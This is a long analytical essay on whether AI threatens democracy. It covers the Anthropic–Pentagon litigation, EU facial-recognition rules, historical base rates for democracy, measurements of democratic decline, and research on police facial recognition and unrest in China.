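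The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised national security work. Lin had seen no evidence that the company would sabotage its model, but the judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon's judgement of that risk. Their decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

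On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

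Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that an essential supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. There is also a democratic argument for his position, since Americans elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's managers. However, that argument assumes the law already forbids whatever the public would want it to forbid, which Anthropic disputed.

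Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. Anthropic could withhold its own model but could not stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's. Competition between suppliers had much the same effect here as competition between countries does in Dafoe's argument. A limit that applied to every supplier would have to come from Congress.

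### Europe's limits on face recognition

In the European Union, the legislature acted first. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition and similar methods to identify people in public places, except in certain cases. Police may use these methods to search for missing people and trafficking victims, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in serious crimes such as murder. They need permission from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Their country must also have passed a law that allows such use. The ban took effect in February 2025.

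In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on them. The act also exempts military and national security uses entirely. Europe placed its limits on ordinary policing, where competition between countries matters least, as one would expect from Dafoe's argument.

The act also lets police search recorded footage for a face, under the looser rules it sets for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, while keeping the ban on live identification. But that ban does little for a protester whom police identify from recorded footage the next morning.

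Hungary tested the act almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law to ban Budapest's Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended prohibited gatherings. Attending was a minor offence, so live identification would have fallen outside the act's exceptions. But the EU relies on national authorities to enforce the ban on live identification, and the act's provisions on fines did not apply until August. The marchers' main protection was therefore their numbers, estimated at 100,000 or more when they marched in June. The police later announced that they would not fine participants.

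## How rare democracy was before the modern era

The claim that mass democracy rested on temporary conditions is more convincing if democracy was rare before those conditions appeared. Writers called democracy an exception long before they worried about AI. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that it might turn out to be "a historical accident, a brief parenthesis that is closing before our eyes". He feared communism most, and the Soviet Union collapsed seven years later. He was wrong about that threat, but democracy could still turn out to be a brief exception.

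### Five thousand years of mostly autocratic states

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel writes that states first appeared about five thousand years ago, and that most of them were dictatorships for nearly all of that time. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries, but states with democratic elements tended to lose those elements as they expanded or as larger neighbours came to dominate them. Mass elections later spread across much of the world in about two hundred years, with a serious reversal in the middle.

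Many social trends have lasted that long and then ended. Europeans began hunting witches in large numbers around 1500, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth century. Others lasted much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and nothing has yet reversed the spread of Christianity, Islam or states.

Garfinkel estimated about an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today. He put today's share at 10 to 50 per cent, depending on the definition. He assumed that at least a million people will still exist and largely govern themselves, so the estimate excludes futures in which humanity has died out or AI systems make the political decisions. After reading comments on the essay, he lowered the figure to 65 per cent and called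 it "mostly made-up".

He reasoned that if democracy spread mainly as a cultural fashion, it would probably fade as other fashions have. If economic change caused it, as the structural view holds, later economic change could help or harm it, and he thought the odds were even at best. Someone who found the two explanations equally likely, and put the chance of decline at 80 per cent under the first and 50 per cent under the second, would put the overall chance at 65 per cent. He did not expect the decline soon. In 2021 he thought it about 70 per cent likely that the average country would have a higher Polity score in 2050.

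### What a base rate can tell us

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The barest version of the argument uses only the age of the trend. Suppose that democracy has been spreading for 200 years and that we are observing it at a random point in its life. It will last another 1,000 years only if its whole life is at least 1,200 years, which would put us in the first sixth of it. The chance of that is one in six. More generally,

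Chance of lasting another t years = a / (a + t)

where a is the trend's age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this kind of reasoning well known in 1993. Garfinkel did not use the formula, although it gives an 83 per cent chance that the trend will end within a thousand years, which is close to his first estimate.

The result depends heavily on what one counts as the trend:

| What has lasted | Age in years | Chance of another 100 years | Chance of another 1,000 years |
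|---|---|---|---|
| The third wave, since 1974 | 52 | 34% | 5% |
| National votes for women and men, since 1893 | 133 | 57% | 12% |
| Mass elections, since the 1820s | about 200 | 67% | 17% |
| Rule through councils, since early Mesopotamia | about 4,000 | 98% | 80% |

The formula also assumes that we know nothing else and are asking at a random moment. But we know something about why democracy spread, and people are more likely to ask how long it will last when it seems to be in trouble. A trend can also return after it ends, as the second and third waves of democratisation showed.

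Readers of Garfinkel's essay asked which past cases should count, and one pointed out that he had used two reference classes. The record of past states clearly counts against democracy. The record of trends that had already lasted two centuries might not, because he gave examples of reversals but no figures for how often they happened. Even if only 5 per cent of such trends had reversed, he could have found plenty of examples.

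The reader suggested building a database of trends. Garfinkel liked the idea but warned that historians may have failed to record many short-lived trends. In the late Roman Empire, for example, Christianity and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus both spread, but only Christianity lasted. A database that missed many trends like sun worship would make trends look more durable than they were.

How rare democracy looks depends partly on whether the count starts with states. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that until about 12,000 years ago they lived in bands without rulers, where everyone took part in group decisions. If he is right, autocracy is a recent exception in human history. Other anthropologists disagree. They reviewed evidence from 34 world regions and found that peoples who did not farm often lived in large, settled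 and unequal groups.

One could also narrow the class to industrial states, where democracy has been common. Choosing between these classes requires knowing why foragers, farming states and industrial states were governed differently. Anyone who knew that could reason directly from the causes and would have little need for the base rate.

### Rulers who did not know what their people produced

Farming states also differed a good deal. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, the political scientist David Stasavage (2020) argues that "early democracy" arose independently in many parts of the world. In an early democracy, a ruler governed jointly with a council or assembly whose members did not owe their positions to him. Sometimes only a small elite took part, but participants were involved often and could refuse their consent.

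The Huron of North America, who call themselves the Wyandot, had councils for the village, the tribe and the whole confederation. Women participated, and a village that disliked a decision generally did not have to follow it. In 1636 a French missionary compared the central council to the Estates General, France's national assembly, which had not met for over twenty years and would not meet again until 1789. When Hernán Cortés reached Tlaxcala in Mexico in 1519, its government reminded him of Venice, Genoa and Pisa because it had no single supreme ruler.

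Stasavage identifies three conditions that favoured early democracy. Communities were small enough for people to attend meetings. Rulers needed their people, especially as soldiers, more than the people needed them, and unhappy subjects could often move away. And rulers did not know how much people produced, or therefore how much tax to demand.

An invented example shows why the third condition matters. A village grows 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 50 in a bad one, and the two are equally common. The villagers need 40 sacks to live, and the ruler cannot tell which kind of year it has been.

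| What the ruler does | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demands 10 sacks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always demands 60 sacks | 60 | The villagers flee or revolt | – |
| Lets a council report the harvest and keep half the surplus | 30 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Sends officials to measure the harvest | 60 | 10 | 35, less the officials' pay |

A ruler who shares power gets more grain than one who demands little, and takes less risk than one who demands a lot. The villagers could lie about the harvest, so the bargain works only if they want what the grain pays for, such as a wall against raiders, and have a say, through a council, in how the ruler spends it. But once officials can measure the harvest for less than 17.5 sacks of grain a year, the ruler does better without the council.

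Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested this idea on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of societies that anthropologists use for comparisons. They examined whether councils were more common where land varied from place to place in how suitable it was for farming, which would make harvests harder for a ruler to judge. *Rediscovering Democracy* (Visnjic, 2020), a review of the book, reports that councils were significantly more common in regions with variable yields. Ahmed and Stasavage also found signs that bureaucracy could take the place of a council.

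Several inventions made it easier for officials to measure production. Writing let them keep records and send reports over long distances, and geometry helped them survey fields. Chinese officials drew "fish scale" maps of individual plots, and knowledge of soils let governments tax fertile land more heavily. Stasavage finds it paradoxical that the progress of civilisation made autocracy work better.

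Medieval Europe kept its assemblies partly because its rulers were bad at administration and taxation. Even Philip the Fair of France (reigned 1285–1314), who is famous for centralising his kingdom, had a permanent central staff of a few dozen people and had to bargain with one local group after another for money. China's government in 1086 and the caliphs' government in Iraq in 850 each took a share of economic output at least ten times as large as the French or English crown did around 1300.

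Iraq also shows how much depended on timing. Before Islam, Arabian rulers had no bureaucracy and governed through councils, since discontented nomads could leave. In the seventh century, Muslim armies conquered an empire and took over the tax bureaucracy it had recently built. The caliphs could then rule without consulting anyone, and their office became hereditary. Stasavage notes that if the conquest had come a century earlier, they would have had no bureaucracy to inherit.

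Visnjic accepts that governments without autocrats existed all over the world for thousands of years, but he objects to calling them all democracies. The label covers both the Roman Republic and the Mesopotamian kingdom of Mari, although Rome had more in common with the modern United States than with Mari. Stasavage defends the broad label by arguing that the boundary between rule by the few and rule by the many was often blurred. For example, only chiefs attended the central council of the Huron, but each had to face another council when he went home. This is a good reason to study such governments together, but it doesn't make them democracies in the modern sense. Garfinkel, who cites Stasavage's book, had already accepted that early democracies were not extremely rare. His claim about rarity concerned states where a large share of the people could vote.

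### Forty cases from the ancient and medieval world

In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) used buildings, monuments and city plans, together with texts where they existed, to measure how polities were governed. This let them study even cities that left no readable records. Their sample has 40 cases from 31 polities in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Most polities appear once, but three appear at two dates and Rome appears at seven.

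The autocracy index is based on six questions. Four concern the concentration of power: where people made the important decisions, who made them, what checks the rulers faced, and whether public art and inscriptions glorified a dynasty. The other two concern inclusion: how easily ordinary people could gather and be heard, and how much information reached them.

Specialists answered each question by scoring several simple indicators, most of them as 0 or 1. A polity scored 1 if its rulers made decisions in a palace, 0.5 if they used a semi-restricted place such as a temple, and 0 if they used a council house. A capital scored 1 if its largest plaza had less than one square metre per inhabitant, and 0 if it had more than about ten.

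Each question's score is the average of its available indicators. A polity that scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on four indicators, with the fifth unknown, gets 0.625 for that question. The six scores add up to an index from 0 (most collective) to 6 (most autocratic).

Athens and the Roman Republic scored as fairly collective, as one would expect, but so did the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), Tlaxcala, the Mexican cities of Teotihuacan and Monte Albán, and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley. None of the three regions was consistently more autocratic than the others. Some of these governments lasted a long time. Feinman and colleagues report that Monte Albán remained relatively collective for more than a thousand years, much longer than mass elections have existed.

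They then checked which features of a society went with a high score. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in the index that a straight-line relationship with each feature accounts for. A value of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | R² |
|---|---|
| Time since farming began in the region | 0.047 |
| Population | 0.112 |
| Number of levels of government | 0.166 |
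| Material and social inequality | 0.367 |
| How officials gained their positions | 0.533 |
| Revenue from outside the local population | 0.537 |
| Spectacular instead of participatory rituals | 0.585 |

Larger polities were only slightly more autocratic. Stasavage had said in an earlier podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, that larger polities tended to be more autocratic until modern transport and communications arrived. The new result is consistent with this, but suggests that size mattered less than he had implied.

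In the Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026), the archaeologist Gary Feinman calls the way rulers financed their authority the strongest factor in whether they shared power. Rituals have a higher R², but he and his colleagues treat them as a way for rulers to reinforce their power. Rulers who lived off mines, trade routes, slave estates or plunder had little reason to share power, while those who taxed local farmers and merchants needed more cooperation. Political scientists make the same argument about modern oil states.

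The sample can't show how common collective government was, because the researchers chose places they knew well. Supporting the Field Museum's announcement that shared government was "far more common than was once believed" would require something closer to a random sample of ancient states. The cases also aren't all independent, since nearly a fifth of them are seven periods in the history of Rome. The study does show that collective governments existed on several continents and in large cities.

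The correlation with revenue also has weaknesses. The same specialists scored both the government and its sources of income, and they knew the theory that linked the two. Some indicators overlap, since a ruler with a palace probably had royal estates as well. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who was already powerful could seize the mines. An open plaza might have held citizens in debate or a crowd watching a king's procession. Feinman and colleagues reduced this last problem by using many indicators but could not remove it.

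Rulers who needed their people's taxes did not always have to share power. China's emperors taxed their farmers heavily and still ruled without councils, because their officials could assess the land and collect the money without the farmers' help. AI might have a similar effect. If it let a government see everyone's income and property, taxpayers could lose bargaining power long before machines replaced their work.

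### What was new about mass suffrage

A society could score high for shared power even if most people had no vote. Inclusion accounts for at most two of the index's six points, so a society in which a few hundred nobles checked one another could count as fairly collective. Athens excluded women and slaves. The Roman Republic comes closest to an ancient exception, because it was large and its male citizens elected their magistrates. But they had to vote in person in Rome, and the most important assembly gave the votes of the rich more weight.

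Large states needed representation before distant citizens could take part regularly in government. In most of medieval Europe, a town could give its deputy binding instructions, and if the king wanted something else, the deputy had to go home and ask. From the fourteenth century, English kings insisted that deputies come with full power to decide. This made Parliament easier for the king to use, but it also let Parliament act for the whole country by majority vote, and in time Parliament became stronger than the crown. Stasavage considers this practice a main source of modern democracy, in which a broad public chooses its representatives but takes little part in government between elections.

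Voting rights first became broad in Britain's North American colonies. Stasavage thinks this happened because land was plentiful and workers were scarce, so settlers who disliked their treatment could leave. The companies that ran the colonies had planned to give orders, but they soon had to govern with elected assemblies, the first of which met at Jamestown, Virginia, in 1619. The same shortage of workers encouraged colonists to enslave Africans, who could not refuse to come and had little chance of escape. Black Americans did not securely gain the same voting rights for another 350 years.

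Power-sharing was not rare before the modern era, but no large state let most of its men vote before the late eighteenth century, or most of its adults before the end of the nineteenth. Garfinkel is right that mass democracy is new, but this history weakens his base rate. Not every society returned to autocracy, and mass suffrage in large states has appeared only once, in a connected development that is still going on, so we cannot tell from it how long such a system usually lasts. His economic argument about automation is therefore stronger.

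## When democracy peaked and how far it has declined

Mass suffrage has spread only once, and by most measures that spread reached its peak early in this century. Nord and colleagues average the world's scores on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in several ways, which give different dates:

| Weighting | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as in 1995 |
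| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as in 1978 |
| By GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

Weighted by territory, the average is back at its level of 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell.

The GDP-weighted average can fall even when no government changes. Suppose an autocracy with a score of 0.1 grows from a tenth of the world economy to a fifth, while the other countries keep an average score of 0.6. The world average falls from 0.55 to 0.50. This average therefore mostly shows how much economic power democracies have, which matters if Boix is right that the strongest countries influence how others are governed.

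All the dated peaks fall between 2000 and 2012, later than the phrase "late twentieth-century democratic order" suggests. The averages begin in 1975, when V-Dem counts only 36 democracies. Huntington's figures for earlier years are no higher. Sheri Berman's *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) puts the share of countries that were democratic at only about 28 per cent in 1987 and more than 60 per cent by 2005.

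Democracy peaked worldwide after 1990, when the United States had no equal rival, as the great-power explanation predicts. People who remember 1950 to 1990 as democracy's best years are probably thinking of North America and Western Europe.

### How many democracies remain

V-Dem classified 87 countries as democracies and 92 as autocracies at the end of 2025, eight fewer democracies than at the peak in 2016. But 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

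The mix of liberal and electoral democracies has changed more than their total number. Liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, while electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. Many countries have thus kept competitive elections but weakened the courts, legislatures and liberties that limit the executive. Autocracies have also become harsher, and the number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

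The decline looks far worse when measured by population. About 74 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, accounts for about 18 percentage points of that 24-point rise, because V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2017.

Freedom House's ratings also changed little by country but sharply by population. It rated 46 per cent of countries Free in 2005 and 45 per cent in 2025, and 76 of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005 still are. But only 21 per cent of the world's people now live in Free countries, down from 46 per cent two decades ago, according to its report *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*. India again accounts for most of the difference, because Freedom House downgraded it to Partly Free in 2020.

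Freedom House found that most of the change was in countries that started out Partly Free. Since 2005, 19 of them have become Not Free, while nine have become Free and stayed so. In 2025, scores fell in 54 countries and rose in 35.

V-Dem's researchers describe the trend with different degrees of alarm. Nord and colleagues count a country as autocratizing once small yearly losses add up to more than 0.1 on the electoral index. They found 44 such countries in 2025 and only 18 democratizing, and they write that democracy faces "existential challenges". The project's steering committee, announcing the same data, wrote that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both statements are accurate, because 44 countries are a quarter of the total.

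### The fall in the United States

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest drop of any country that year. It ranked 51st of 179 countries in 2025. There is about a two-thirds chance that the true 2025 value lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

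The United States' electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. The formula for V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index implies that its liberal score fell from about 0.89 to 0.74. The largest declines were in freedom of expression and in limits on the executive, such as whether Congress investigates misconduct. Experts rate elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 figure still relies on the 2024 election. V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, but the country is close enough to the threshold that it might still be one.

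Freedom House recorded a much smaller change, lowering the American score by three points in 2025 to 81 out of 100. The score was 93 in 2005. The 2025 drop is 3 per cent of the scale, while V-Dem's is 18 per cent. The two organisations ask different questions, but a gap this wide makes it important to know how reliable experts' scores are.

### Whether experts have become stricter

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) suggests that part of the measured decline may reflect changes in how experts judge governments. V-Dem's statistical model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant, so if years of headlines about dying democracies made all of them stricter, scores would fall even if governments had not changed.

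The two researchers therefore looked for facts that can be established with little judgement. Leaders who ban rivals or take over the media usually do so to win elections. If many of them were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing elections less often.

Little and Meng found no such change. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times and tried to evade it 60 times, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008. An index averaging twelve objective measures was close to its record high in 2020. When the researchers weighted it by population, it fell from about 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China.

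V-Dem's researchers replied that these facts miss the way recent leaders have weakened democracy. A government can leave the election rules alone while putting loyal judges in the courts and pressuring broadcasters. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) also showed that, among the more democratic countries, the objective index has a correlation of only 0.16 with V-Dem's electoral index.

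On V-Dem's electoral index, 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022 and 11 clearly improved. V-Dem's researchers doubt that pessimism among the experts who rate countries could have much effect on the scores. The experts answer narrow questions, for example about violence during an election, and choose from defined answers rather than rating "democracy" as a whole. New experts also rate selected years back to 1900, which gives them a longer perspective. But the researchers accept that their model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

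The low correlation is a smaller problem for Little and Meng's index than it appears. The index falls when a popular government fairly wins re-election, so it is a poor guide to any single country, as they acknowledge. Across all countries, though, the good and bad fortunes of ruling parties should roughly cancel out. Their steady rate of defeat is therefore evidence that elections could still remove governments in 2020, although it is weak evidence about courts or the press. The two sides' findings are largely compatible if leaders weakened the limits on their power but did not become much harder to vote out.

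*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pessimism about global democracy changes how experts see a single country, using a survey of 334 V-Dem experts and an analysis plan registered in advance. Most of them (88 per cent) thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. A random half were asked about the global trend first, to put it in their minds, and then about the country they knew best. The other half answered in the opposite order. Everyone also rated the trend in that country's restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. The scale ran from 0, a large decline, to 1, a large improvement.

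| Trend in the expert's own country | Asked about it first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made the experts gloomier about restaurants, but the effect on their view of local democracy could be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can distinguish global from local trends in their own subject. Ratings the experts had already given V-Dem also followed their views of the local trend more closely than their views of the global one.

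The experiment makes a large bias less likely but does not rule one out. The range for democracy includes −0.08, so experts may have been as suggestible about democracy as about restaurants. Also, the question order only reminded people of a belief nearly all of them already held. If a decade of bad news had made every expert stricter, the experiment would have found no difference, because both halves of the sample would have been stricter.

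Little and Meng's data end in 2020 or 2021, so they can't be used to judge the American decline. Their measures would have missed most of it anyway, because the United States held no national election in 2025. A count of how often ruling parties lost elections between 2021 and 2025 would be a better test of the global trend.

The 2025 index from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company that also relies largely on experts, gives some indirect evidence. Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says* reports that almost three-quarters of the 167 countries and territories covered improved or stayed the same. The world average rose from 5.17 to 5.19 out of 10, while the American score fell by 0.2 to 7.65.

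If all experts had become gloomier each year, this index should have kept falling too. The result covers only one year, and the EIU's experts may differ from V-Dem's, but it suggests that experts still report improvement when they see it. It also makes the American decline more credible, although V-Dem may have exaggerated its size.

### Why rich democracies have seldom failed

A democracy can decline for years without ending. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, roughly $16,000 in 2017 prices. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, tested the claim on 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They left out income from oil, which doesn't seem to protect democracy in the same way. The first two columns below give their estimates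 for an average democracy in the early twenty-first century, and the third converts these into a yearly risk.

| Income per head | Chance of surviving 20 years | Risk of breakdown per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | just over 1 in 3 | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

Since 2000, military coups have become less common and takeovers by elected leaders more common, but Brownlee and Miao found that the overall risk of democratic breakdown did not rise. Nearly three-quarters of the breakdowns between 2000 and 2019 happened in countries with incomes below $6,602. The clear exception was Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had dismantled democracy by about 2018, although the country was 70 per cent richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

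Brownlee and Miao also found that backsliding usually stopped short of breakdown. Of the 30 democracies that backslid between 2000 and 2019, eight broke down. Another 20 broke down without a measurable period of backsliding first. They think party competition protects democracy, because a leader who wants to rule indefinitely has to defeat rivals and keep supporters who object to dictatorship.

Nord and colleagues report less reassuring figures. Of the countries autocratizing in 2025, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have already become autocracies. Most of the other 13 joined the list of autocratizing countries only in the past two years, so their decline may have further to go. But the list covers only declines still under way, so it leaves out democracies that have already recovered and countries such as Turkey, where the decline ended in a stable autocracy.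 For this reason, 15 in 28 is not the probability that the next democracy to start declining will become an autocracy.

The two groups also disagree about when a democracy has ended. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018. Brownlee and Miao noted in 2022 that only one major research team did so, and they did not count Hungary as a breakdown. Hungary was well above the income threshold, so if V-Dem is right, Turkey was not the only rich democracy to break down.

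A second case would not overturn the general finding. If 40 democracies at $20,000 per head each had a 3 per cent risk of breakdown over twenty years, we would expect about one breakdown, and two would be unsurprising. Several more in the next decade would suggest that wealth no longer protects democracy as well as it did.

Berman explains why that might happen. Scholars who studied the collapse of democracy between the world wars thought wealth protected it indirectly. Economic development usually produced a large middle class and gave poorer people a realistic hope of rising. It also created divisions that cut across one another, so that people who disagreed about religion might still belong to the same union. Where growth did not have these effects, the scholars expected democracy to be fragile.

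Their main example was Germany, which had Europe's strongest industry before the First World War and lost its democracy in 1933. Germany was rich for its time but much poorer than Argentina in 1975, so the example challenges Przeworski and Limongi less than it seems to. The example still matters if democracy depends on how a society compares with its neighbours and how it divides its wealth, rather than on its absolute income.

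Berman thinks the United States has lost many of the conditions these scholars described. Inequality is near its highest level in the country's history, and people are less likely to move up. The parties used to include liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, but each has become more uniform. Americans also increasingly live among people who agree with them.

She argues that the reversal in newer democracies was predictable too. The democratic waves of 1848 and after each world war all receded, because overthrowing a dictator is easier than building courts and habits of compromise. France declared its first republic in the 1790s and was still replacing its constitution in 1958, after part of its army rebelled.

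Her argument explains which countries were vulnerable better than when they would decline. American inequality and party division grew for decades before V-Dem recorded the country's largest decline, and a theory that predicts trouble without saying when is hard to prove wrong. Berman also points out that most democracies that failed between the wars were new. The United States is a rich, old democracy, and V-Dem still counts it as a democracy after its decline in 2025. If it stopped being one, that would be much stronger evidence against the durability of rich democracies than the declines of Turkey and Hungary.

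### What happened before AI

Every date given for democracy's peak is at least ten years before November 2022, when ChatGPT, the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass public, was released. Freedom House has recorded more losses than gains every year since 2006. By V-Dem's count, autocratizing countries began to outnumber democratizing ones in 2012 and reached a record of 50 in 2021. Of the 44 countries still autocratizing in 2025, 36 had started before 2023. This somewhat overstates the share of older cases, because V-Dem's method identifies a decline only after the losses have added up.

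Much of the fall in the population average also came early. In its report on 2022, which Little and Meng quote, V-Dem said the average person's level of democracy had already fallen back to its 1986 level. It is now back to its 1978 level, but the comparison is rough because V-Dem recalculates its scores every year.

Generative AI therefore cannot have started the decline. Older kinds of machine learning, such as facial recognition and software that ranks social media posts, spread during the 2010s, so they could have contributed to the later part of the decline but not to its start after the peaks of 2000 and 2003.

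The largest declines in freedom did not require AI. Freedom House attributes them to wars, coups, repression by established autocrats, and elected leaders who weakened their institutions. Mali's score fell 53 points in twenty years, the largest drop of any country, after coups in 2012, 2020 and 2021. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021, and the new judges let him run for re-election.

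The decline of democracy has not clearly accelerated since chatbots arrived. The number of autocratizing countries fell from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, although Nord and colleagues warn that later data may raise the recent figure. The United States is the major exception, since its democracy declined after AI was already in wide use. But its largest losses concern what the president did and what Congress failed to investigate, neither of which requires AI.

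The dates are much weaker evidence about AI's future effect, because a technology can worsen a decline it did not cause. The earlier decline also makes AI's effect harder to measure, since a country that becomes less democratic in the next few years may only be continuing its earlier path. A fair test would have to compare countries where democracy was declining at similar rates and that then adopted AI surveillance at different times.

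## Whether machine surveillance keeps autocrats in power

Researchers compared local police forces in China that bought facial recognition at different times, and found that the technology reduced unrest. But a government with fewer protests does not necessarily last longer, since rulers also lose power through coups, elections and wars, and some survive protests every year. Most of the evidence concerns protests, and the evidence about whether surveillance keeps governments in power is much weaker.

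### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) linked records of unrest, police purchases and AI companies. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They then searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one, signed in 2018, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

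The researchers compared prefectures, the administrative level between provinces and counties. After unrest in a prefecture, its police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the next quarter. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

This response makes it hard to measure the software's effect. If police buy the most facial recognition where people are angriest, those places may also have the most protests, even if the software works. Beraja and colleagues therefore needed a cause of unrest unrelated to police purchases, and used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, two cities may be equally restless, but a thunderstorm can keep people at home in one of them.

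A statistical procedure took 18 measures of the weather, such as rain, wind and visibility, and selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether people were protesting elsewhere that day. The result was a figure for how strongly each prefecture's weather favoured unrest in each quarter.

Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial-recognition software. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases (a measure of how much purchases typically vary) cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, so a spell that would normally have brought eight extra incidents would have brought six. Where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because someone still had to watch the footage.

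Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random. A well-run local government might buy more AI of every kind and also settle more grievances before they led to protests. To check this, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis with something that should have no effect. They used facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Those purchases did not clearly weaken the link between weather and unrest. The researchers also could not explain their main result by past unrest, police hiring or local leaders' hopes of promotion.

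The design is strong, but the estimate is imprecise. On the study's scale, police AI reduced the effect of the weather by 0.23, with a standard error of 0.12, which is about at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The placebo estimate was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03. The gap between the two estimates could be due to chance, so the placebo test supports the conclusion but does not settle it.

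The estimate also covers only unrest that the weather helped to cause, and people angry enough to protest in a storm may be harder to deter. Censorship is a smaller worry than one might expect, because China's censors have mostly tolerated reports of local unrest. The researchers also found similar numbers of events in data from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States.

Beraja and colleagues think AI supplies one part of the Chinese state's power to coerce people, but they do not conclude that it is the main reason for China's political stability. They measured unrest, so their study is evidence that facial recognition leads to fewer protests. It does not show whether the Communist Party would have been in any danger without the technology.

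### What the contracts did for AI companies

The same study found that repression helped the companies that sold the software. Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

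One reason is that a company working for the police may get video from street cameras, which it can also use to train software for shops. The contracts also bring in money. To separate these benefits from the general advantage of having a government customer, the researchers looked at companies whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with as much unrest. Those companies' output grew much less.

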